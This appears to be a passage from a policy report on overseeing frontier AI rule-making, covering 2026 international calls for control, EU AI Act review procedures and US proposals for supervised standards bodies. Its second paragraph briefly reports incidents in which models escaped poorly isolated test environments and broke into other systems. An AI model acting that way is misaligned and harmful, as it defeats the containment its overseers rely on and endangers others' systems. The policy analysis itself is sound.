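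On September 21, 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not define those thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at the launch.

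On October 13, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they wanted an international body to set standards for containing such systems and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. They also wanted developers to keep these models disconnected from outside networks at first. The letter followed incidents in which models escaped poorly isolated test environments and broke into other systems.

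The scientists' letter gives the proposed body no legal power over laboratories (Arab48, *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة*, 2026), although Nichols (2026) calls it a regulator in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The scientists wanted to develop it in consultation with governments. Toby Walsh, who signed the letter, compared the body's purpose to the study of aviation accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries could share incident reports without adopting a single system of regulation.

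This body would be a rule-maker, since it would write containment standards, and somebody would still have to review them. But its registry could be very useful to a separate overseer. If three developers followed the same containment rule and a model escaped in each case, the overseer would have strong evidence for annulling the rule. Walsh's more modest version would provide this evidence without asking any state to give up control of its own rules.

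Not everyone saw a need for the new body. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Containment standards try to prevent such failures, so his objection is weaker against them than against claims about human extinction. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. CNA also reports that two days before the letter, the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. An international overseer would depend on the same kind of permission, which a government could withdraw during a dispute.

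Governments and companies signed a further text in Paris on November 9. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, under the oversight of those authorities. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. On international oversight, the signatories agreed only that it was worth exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with reporting incidents.

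The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting. BetaKit reported that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

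The companies themselves asked for more oversight. On November 30, Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen reported that there were still no new laws.

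These statements strengthen the case that developers would accept an overseer. But a company can sincerely support binding limits in general and still fight the first decision that delays its own model. None of the September, October or November texts gives an international body the power to approve or annul a rule, so we can't infer from them how much authority governments or companies would give up.

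### Does prior approval need more legitimacy?

An overseer arguably needs a stronger claim to authority to approve rules in advance than to annul them later. Where silence counts as refusal, it can block a rule without acting or giving reasons. Nobody can then check whether its judgement is better than the rule-maker's, so nobody can tell whether it passes Raz's test. Buchanan and Keohane's standard also requires that people be able to dispute its reasoning, which they can't do if it gives none. By contrast, an overseer that annuls a rule has to choose which one, explain what is wrong with it and face people who may have seen it work well.

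A non-sovereign overseer has particular trouble defending a refusal that results from its own failure to act. For example, a national parliament might tighten a safety test, subject to an international body's approval within 90 days. If two large members stay away from the meeting, the body has no quorum and the stricter test does not take effect. Voters in that country could reasonably ask why a foreign body that never voted should overrule the people they elected.

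The opposite view is that later annulment needs more legitimacy because developers may already have relied on the rule, while refusing a new rule usually preserves the status quo. An overseer that can annul rules can also choose among hundreds already in force, and it may target those of its opponents.

An overseer's silence also matters under later annulment, because it leaves a dangerous rule in force. The public may never notice this, whereas developers notice silence under prior approval because it stops them from doing something. The complaint about silence is therefore mostly about overseers that don't have to explain themselves, and the deadline for a written decision discussed earlier would address much of it under either kind of review.

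How strong a claim to authority an overseer needs probably depends on who made the rule and what the rule does. If a private standards body wants to loosen a safeguard, it is proposing to expose other people to more danger, and nobody elected it. An overseer with a fairly modest claim can justifiably make it wait. To block a stricter rule from an elected parliament, an international body would need a much stronger claim, such as a treaty that the same parliament had recently ratified and a written finding that the rule would cause serious harm in other countries.

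A new overseer with little power of its own might find its refusals easier to enforce than its annulments, even though the refusals are sometimes harder to justify. A rule-maker that is refused approval only has to leave the old text in place, and outsiders can easily see if it doesn't. After an annulment, developers may have to withdraw a product or repeat months of tests, so they have more reason to resist.

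## How the European Union reviews its rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has something close to layered review for AI. Its AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Delegated acts, a code of practice and technical standards fill in the details, and each goes through a different kind of review. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act for the first time. The changes took effect on July 27, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin. They removed a review power that older guides to the Act still describe.

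Three institutions matter here. The Commission is the EU's executive, Parliament is directly elected, and the Council represents the member states' governments.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who reviews it | When | What they ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | The Court of Justice | After adoption | Is it lawful under the Treaties? |
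| Delegated act | The Commission | Parliament and the Council | Up to six months before it takes effect | Does either of us object? |
| Code of Practice | Outside experts, in a process the Commission runs | The Commission, advised by the member states | Before companies can rely on it | Does it cover the Act's duties? |
| Harmonised standard | Private standards organizations | The Commission, which must answer formal objections | Before or after it gains legal effect | Does it meet the Act's requirements? |

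### The Act itself

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) report in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. No outside body had to agree before it took effect. The Court of Justice can annul it afterwards, but only on the Treaty's narrow legal grounds. The most important text therefore gets no outside review in advance, which reverses the usual layered design. The EU can defend this because elected politicians made the rule.

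Legislation is slow, though. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, for AI in certain sensitive fields and a year later for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so the Commission proposed postponing the duties. Parliament voted for the change on June 16, the Council agreed on June 29, and it took effect six days before the first date.

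### Moving the computing threshold

The Commission can change or add to non-essential parts of the Act through delegated acts, but only under the provisions listed in Article 97.

The list includes the computing threshold for systemic risk, which is roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold was quickly going out of date because smaller models were becoming more capable.

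To change it, the Commission consults national experts, adopts a text and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Article 97 does not limit the grounds for objecting. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

Silence therefore counts as consent, as it does for ICANN's Standard Bylaws. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and the Commission then raised the threshold to 10^26. The presumption would no longer cover the model, and the developer could drop the extra safety duties unless the Commission classified the model individually. The change would loosen a safeguard, yet it would take effect even if Parliament and the Council let the three months pass without considering it.

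The same wait applies to a stricter threshold, but Parliament and the Council can shorten it by telling the Commission early that they won't object. Using the earlier figures for a good new safeguard, a 180-day wait causes twice the loss of a 90-day one, while clearance within two days avoids nearly all of the loss. The Commission can also classify a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Providers can contest the decision, and Novelli and colleagues expect some to do so.

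The Commission holds these powers for five years at a time, and they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke a power at any time, but this is more useful for deterring future delegated acts than for undoing past ones, because existing acts stay in force. If Parliament came to regret a higher threshold after a year, revoking the power would leave that threshold in place and stop the Commission from lowering it through another delegated act. Only new legislation could then change it.

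### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms. Article 53 deals mainly with documentation and copyright for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, turns these duties into specific commitments.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, organized the drafting of the code of practice. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, references to the Office mean the Commission. The Office chose unpaid experts to lead the working groups and write the text. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

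| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 30, 2024 | The AI Office opens a consultation and invites participants |
| November 14, 2024 | First draft |
| December 19, 2024 | Second draft |
| March 11, 2025 | Third draft |
| May 2, 2025 | The Act's deadline passes without a final text |
| July 10, 2025 | Final version |
| August 1, 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board find the Code adequate |
| August 2, 2025 | The duties begin to apply |

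Unlike people who write technical standards, the experts did not need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts, while other groups mostly had to make their case in writing or at four large plenary meetings. *Article 56* partly supports this difference, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in the drafting, while civil society groups and others "may support the process". Providers also know their own models best, but they have an interest in commitments that are easy to meet.

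The experts had to promise that for five years they would not disclose details of the drafting without the AI Office's permission. This makes it harder for outsiders to find out why a commitment changed between drafts.

In April 2025, a critique on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the drafting process conflicted with EU law's procedural requirements and that the third draft went beyond the duties in the Act. It urged the Commission to examine the text rigorously and not to approve it without changes.

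The formal review took 22 days. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the approved text had twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, according to *Governance*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

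The AI Office had followed every draft, so the quick review may still have been careful. But the Office had also chosen the drafters and run the process, and it is part of the Commission, which judged the result. It would have been awkward for the Commission to find the Code inadequate the day before the duties began to apply. The Board was the only reviewer clearly outside the Commission.

The AI Office also wrote in-house the template for the summary of a model's training data, although the Act lists that summary among the matters for the Code. It presented its preliminary ideas to the Code's participants once and accepted written comments. The template therefore got less outside scrutiny than the voluntary Code, even though every provider has to use it, including those that did not sign the Code.

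### What adequacy gives a signatory

A company that signs an adequate code can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Code is still non-binding (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*). It also creates no presumption that a signatory has complied with the Act, so the Commission could find that a company that followed the Code still broke the Act.

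Signing the code of practice mostly makes supervision less burdensome. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to find another adequate way to show that it complies with the law, and can expect more requests for information. Twenty-six companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show separately that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

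Before the 2026 amendments, the Commission could also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, which required consulting a committee of member-state representatives. The European Parliament and Council removed this power, reasoning that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. In 2025 the Commission and the Board jointly assessed whether a code was adequate, but under the amendments the Commission decides alone, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Future codes will therefore get a weaker outside check than the first one did.

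Without an implementing act, the Commission can no longer exceed its implementing powers by approving a code, which partly answers the objection raised on Verfassungsblog. But the change may make a code harder to challenge in court, because a company could struggle to persuade the Court of Justice that a published opinion on a voluntary text is an act the court can annul.

If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules of its own through an implementing act. The Commission then writes the rules instead of reviewing them, but the committee of member-state representatives has to examine its draft.

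The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to act against providers of new models, but it must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began. No published enforcement decision appears to have tested the Code yet, so it is unclear how much protection a signatory gets.

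### Changing the Code

*Article 56* contains little about revising codes. The AI Office should encourage and help with reviewing and adapting them "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge. The first Code should be reviewed at least every two years. The Commission must also keep checking whether codes achieve their objectives.

The article does not separate important changes from minor ones or set a deadline for assessing a revised code. It also leaves unclear whether companies could rely on a new version before the Commission had assessed it. If the drafters relaxed a commitment to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, the Commission would presumably have to assess the new text, because its duty covers codes in general. A designer who borrows this approach should state explicitly that revisions must be assessed and specify which version applies until they are.

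### Harmonised standards

Private standards organizations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the participants must reach consensus. These standards still have more legal force than the Code. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

Under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, a member state or Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to publish the reference to the standard, restrict it, refuse it or withdraw it. This allows review both before and after a standard gains legal effect. Withdrawing the reference ends the presumption that companies following the standard comply with the law, but companies can still use the standard. The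 Commission can't rewrite the standard, though it can issue its own technical requirements, called common specifications.

For general-purpose models, this procedure was still mostly theoretical in late 2025, because the Commission had not yet requested a standard. The Code serves in place of a standard until one exists. The amended Act requires the Commission to request more standards work, but for high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

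### Does private standard-setting escape democratic control?

Gstrein and colleagues describe the Act as largely a product-safety and standardisation law and conclude that complex questions about its democratic legitimacy remain. For example, if the Act requires a provider to reduce systemic risk and a private committee decides how much reduction is enough, the committee has made a political decision.

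Private standard-setters remain under some democratic control. Parliament and the Council set the duties, and the Commission decides whether a standard gets legal effect. Member states and Parliament can object, and a company can usually choose another way to comply. Keeping the final decision with the Commission also reduces the risk of breaching *Meroni*'s limits on delegated discretion.

The claim is stronger in practice. An objector has to find the flaw in a long technical document and explain it to the Commission, which takes expertise that many governments may lack. The right to object also doesn't help when a standard does not exist. Late standards were one reason Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for regulated products. The standards organizations therefore helped delay protections that Parliament had voted for,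 although no one had to argue that the protections were wrong. The Commission could not fill the gap in time because the common specifications were also late.

Democratic control is arguably weakest over the Code, which currently contains most of the detailed provisions for general-purpose models. Parliament can block a new computing threshold and object to a harmonised standard, but it has no formal right to object to the Code. The AI Office consulted members of Parliament in every drafting round, but Article 56 did not require this, so the Office could leave them out next time.

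### Which powers the EU has used

The EU has used few of these review powers on AI rules. The Commission and the Board assessed the Code of Practice in 2025 and found it adequate, which gave the Code its legal effect. As of July 2026, Parliament and the Council had not revoked any of the Commission's original powers to make delegated acts; the amended Article 97 keeps them all and adds two. Neither institution appears to have blocked a delegated act under the AI Act, but that may only mean that the Commission has sent them few. No one appears to have formally objected to an AI standard either.

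A more serious test should come by August 2, 2027, when the Commission has to have adopted delegated acts that let companies skip some high-risk requirements where other product-safety laws protect people at least as well. Parliament and the Council will then have three months, or six if either asks for more time, to decide whether those laws do.

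## Proposals for a supervised frontier AI standards body in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 the government dealt with frontier models one at a time. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

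Several people have proposed a private body that would write rules for frontier developers under a federal agency's supervision. Their proposals cover funding, membership and testing in some detail, but most leave out how the agency would review the rules.

### Thomas's two tracks

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, published the first of his two plans in April 2026. Under it, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory organization. The agency would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry safety group that includes every major frontier developer except xAI. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members.

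The Forum would write rules on matters such as minimum testing periods, outside audits and safety spending. A full rule would need public comment and the agency's approval, and the statute would require the agency to decide within months. Minor changes, such as updating benchmarks or adjusting test procedures, could take effect at once, and the agency would have a limited time to suspend and reconsider them. This layered review is nearly the same as the SEC's, though Thomas does not specify how long the agency would have to suspend a minor change or who would decide that a change is minor.

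That decision could be harder than his examples suggest. Thomas imagines a rule that makes a developer run extra safety tests if its model scores above a threshold on a biological-risk benchmark. If the threshold were 70 and a new model scored 75, the Forum would clearly loosen the rule by raising the threshold to 80, because the developer could then skip the extra tests. But the Forum could get the same result by replacing old questions with harder ones. The model might then score only 60, even though the new benchmark looks more demanding. The agency would have to check how a benchmark update affects models near the threshold before treating the update as minor.

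### Approval for every new rule

In July, Thomas proposed that the agency approve all new rules before they take effect, because he read the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation as forbidding a private body's rules from taking effect without government approval. In April he had thought that giving the agency the final say would satisfy the doctrine. His July reading is cautious, because the courts have not settled the point.

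He does not mention the fast track again. He may have dropped it, or he may not consider a benchmark update a new rule. Suppose the agency had approved a rule requiring developers to pass the body's current set of tests. The body could change the tests every month without a new filing if updates did not count as new rules, but it would have to submit every change to the agency if they did.

The July plan also addresses the possibility that the standards body writes too few rules. Thomas argues that a private rule-maker's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. The plan would therefore let the agency order the body to propose a rule on a particular subject by a statutory deadline, and put its own rule into force if the response was inadequate. This combines FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite one.

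An agency with both powers could take over the drafting, especially if politicians controlled it. Thomas says the SEC rarely edits the rules of the bodies it supervises, but he would still limit the AI agency in four ways:

- it could edit rules only on subjects the statute assigns to the private body
- it would have to take public comment on its requests for new rules
- it would need a reasoned basis for any rulemaking of its own
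- courts could review disputes between it and the private body

These limits would stop some abuses. If the agency ordered the body to test models for political bias, a court could object that the body exists to prevent catastrophes. But biological tests would be within the body's scope. If the agency shortened one to speed up releases, a challenger would have to show that the agency's reasons were poor, and few developers would want to bring that case.

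Thomas's July proposal sets no deadline for the agency's own decision and does not specify whether silence would count as approval or refusal. The agency, not the private body, would define which companies count as frontier developers, starting with any that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The private body's existing members might otherwise choose a definition that suits themselves.

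### Google's FARO

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) links to Thomas's April article and proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it, independent directors and company representatives would sit on its board, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy could oversee it. Google does not specify which of FARO's rules would need the department's approval, which the department could annul later, or whether it could edit any of them.

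Google lists NERC, FINRA, the New York Stock Exchange and state bar associations as precedents, and describes them all as working under a government agency's supervision and "ultimate veto". But NERC needs approval for every standard, while FINRA can put some changes into force at once. The list therefore doesn't settle whether an AI standards body would need approval before its rules take effect, and Congress could copy either arrangement and claim to be following Google's proposal.

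At first, FARO would have few rules of its own. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and independent auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) calls the audits voluntary. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would also attest to FARO that it had followed its framework. This arrangement has the same weakness as the annual check of Anthropic's policy, since a developer could loosen its framework and still pass. Common standards and audits against them would come later.

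The auditors would send their final reports to FARO in confidence, after the developer had a chance to correct problems. An overseer would also need those reports to judge whether a rule was working, but Google's proposal does not provide for sharing them.

Google would also let either FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, define a frontier model. That definition would eventually replace a threshold of 10^26 operations. If FARO wrote it, FARO would be choosing its own members.

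### Hassabis and quarterly tests

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body much like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Frontier labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to deploy a frontier model in the United States.

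Hassabis says the federal government could oversee the body, but he does not say who would review its rules or at what stage. This matters in practice because he expects the body to update its tests perhaps every three months. If an agency took 90 days to approve each update, developers would always be taking tests written for the previous quarter's models.

Requiring approval for each update would also make the tests harder to keep secret. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own hidden tests so that labs cannot tune their models to pass them, but every official who approved an update would see the questions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with access to every lab's unreleased models would become a major target for spies. The agency could reduce both delay and exposure by approving the method for choosing tests once, as suggested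 earlier, and then checking a sample of the updates.

This would work only if the agency could tell whether a new set of tests was as strict as the old one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the top, and published results often omit their uncertainty. The agency might have to require the body to run both sets of tests on the same models before each change.

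Some decisions in Hassabis's plan are much more important than a quarterly update. The body would set the benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. Someone would also have to decide when voluntary review becomes compulsory. These look like fundamental rules, but Hassabis does not say who would have to approve them.

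The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions". Their support is weak evidence of what kind of rule review they would accept, because the plan did not call for a particular kind.

### The Treasury-backed plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg said the SEC would oversee the new body. Fortune adds that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. That claim seems too strong, since FERC supervises NERC and the FTC supervises the horseracing Authority under separate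 statutes.

Neither Fortune nor Thomas reports how the SEC would review the body's rules. If Congress extended the securities procedure to AI, the body would get both tracks, prior approval and later annulment, but its proposed rules would also be approved by default when the SEC missed a deadline. The SEC knows this procedure well, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for security clearances that it would need to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

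### Cato and coercive decisions

After Thomas's April plan, the closest description of layered review comes from the Cato Institute, which rejects the proposal it describes. In Cato's account of a FINRA for AI, a federal agency would "approve or review" the body's "most consequential standards" and have the final word when a decision could stop a lab from deploying a model. Cato does not define "consequential", and "approve or review" leaves open whether the agency would act before or after a standard took effect.

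Cato would instead divide the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows its field. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the Commerce Department, would decide which models are covered and set a minimum level of testing for all the bodies. Cato concedes that Congress would have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

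Under this plan, more coercive decisions get more review. Private bodies could update technical standards continuously. A federal agency would either make the decisions that compel disclosure, punish a lab or block a release, or promptly review them before they take effect. This fits the nondelegation cases, which mostly concern private power over unwilling companies.

It fits safety less well, because loosening a test doesn't coerce anyone. A body could immediately drop half of its biological tests as long as it stayed above CAISI's minimum. Most of the protection would therefore depend on how high CAISI set that minimum and how often it raised it.

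The table compares the proposals as they stood in December 2026. "Not stated" means the published proposal, or the reporting on it, does not settle the point.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Which need prior approval | Which the overseer reviews later | Who else may edit them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Frontier Model Forum | Full rules | Minor changes | Agency has the final say | Published article |
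| Thomas, July | Private body | All new rules | Not stated | Agency, within limits | Published article |
| Google | FARO | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Company proposal |
| Hassabis | Standards body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Personal essay |
| Treasury-backed plan | FINRA-style body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently stalled |
| Cato | Several private bodies | Coercive decisions | Not stated | Agencies set minimum requirements | Published article |

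### Plans that review something else

Some proposals would put the government in charge of judging models, companies or private bodies, which leaves less need for an overseer of rules.

OpenAI's plan concentrates on models: CAISI would evaluate the most capable ones and recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. TechCentral reports that in June Amodei argued for stronger control, by a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration with statutory power to block unsafe models. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and described them as "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

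The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed private governance, in which the government certifies private bodies and developers choose whether to join one. Members get some protection from lawsuits. As Thomas describes the model, if one member has a serious safety lapse, the whole body can lose its certificate, and every other member then loses its protection. This threat should make developers prefer strict bodies, but Thomas doubts that the threat would work in a body with only a few members.

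In this system the government reviews the rule-maker, and its main remedy is withdrawing the body's certificate, which is much blunter than annulling a rule. If one of a body's forty rules was too weak, an overseer with the usual power to annul rules could strike out that one. An agency that could only withdraw the certificate would have to punish the careful members too, so it might tolerate the weak rule for a long time.

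California's bill SB-813 takes a related approach. A state commission would set standards and license independent organizations to verify AI companies. These organizations would mostly apply the commission's rules, and companies that passed would get liability benefits. Thomas objects that participation would be voluntary and that AI companies would have no direct part in writing the standards.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. According to Lau and colleagues, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per day. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. More frequent audits would catch breaches sooner, but the companies would still write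 their own frameworks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, who appealed to the Senate in September, would have the government set binding minimum standards instead of leaving rule-making to a private body. A federal overseer would therefore have no industry body to check. The courts would review the standards, and states that thought them too weak could set stricter ones.

### A standards authority run by the labs

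According to a September 24 report by The Information, relayed in 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had considered a public-private AI regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled over the summer after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

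On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The labs had originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit auditors and clarify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The companies had not decided who would belong, whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide testing with CAISI. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but they could come under SAFA's standards later because SAFA would write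 the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation.

The SAFA proposal describes no agency with power to approve or annul SAFA's standards. The labs modeled SAFA on FINRA, but the plan lacks the part of FINRA's system that matters most here. SAFA could add a reviewer by contract, for example by agreeing that it would not loosen a testing standard without an outside panel's consent and that it could not remove this requirement on its own. The companies could still leave, but they would have to do so publicly.

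The companies hoped to start at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor examines the company, and a board committee reviews compliance.

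These layers of supervision cover a company's conduct, but the accord gives nobody outside the company a say in the text of its internal rules.

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent is a member. The task force's report to the president is due in 120 days, around early February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the report will cover standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Clayton has pointed to the risk-management models that the SEC and the Federal Reserve use, which might favor a supervised body, but he has not committed to one.

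Clayton's more definite plans concern incidents. He said on October 17 that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. Trahan criticized the task force for lacking authorization from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections.

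The accord began to acquire deadlines on December 3, when officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to do:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
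| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditor could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The published commitments also don't specify who decides whether those standards are high enough. If each company decides for itself, the accord has no common rules for an overseer to review.

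### Who pays and who sits on the board

Any body that depends on AI companies for money and expertise could end up serving them. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that under Google's plan the companies would help fund FARO, supply much of its knowledge and take part in governing it. He also worries that balancing safety against speed to market in a global race, as Google wants, could make a company's release schedule part of the national interest.

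Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. A majority of public directors may not be enough, since their interests can shift. The article recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", though the companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

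Thomas answers some of this in his July plan. In April he had wanted a board seat for every member company, but he later decided that members should elect the industry directors together, so that no single firm could easily push through a rule that hurt its rivals. Independent directors would outnumber the industry directors by two or three. A new independent director would need majority support from both the industry directors and the sitting independent directors.

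That last safeguard also gives the industry a veto. On a board with six industry and eight independent directors, three industry directors could block any independent candidate by withholding their votes. Thomas reasonably wants independent directors whom the companies respect, but a candidate known for delaying releases might never be approved.

His funding plan is to charge companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would spread the cost more widely than membership fees, but Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and build AI models, so it would not satisfy the authors' demand for money from outside the industry. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, so meeting that demand for a drafting staff of 50 would take roughly $50 million a year from Congress or donors, and he considers money from Congress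 unstable.

Thomas also argues that capture threatens every kind of regulation, including the present system, in which companies lobby out of public view. Formal rulemaking would at least show outsiders what the industry asked for. This is a good argument for having a supervised body rather than none, but it is weaker for a plan like SAFA's, which reportedly includes no public comment and no agency required to respond to it.

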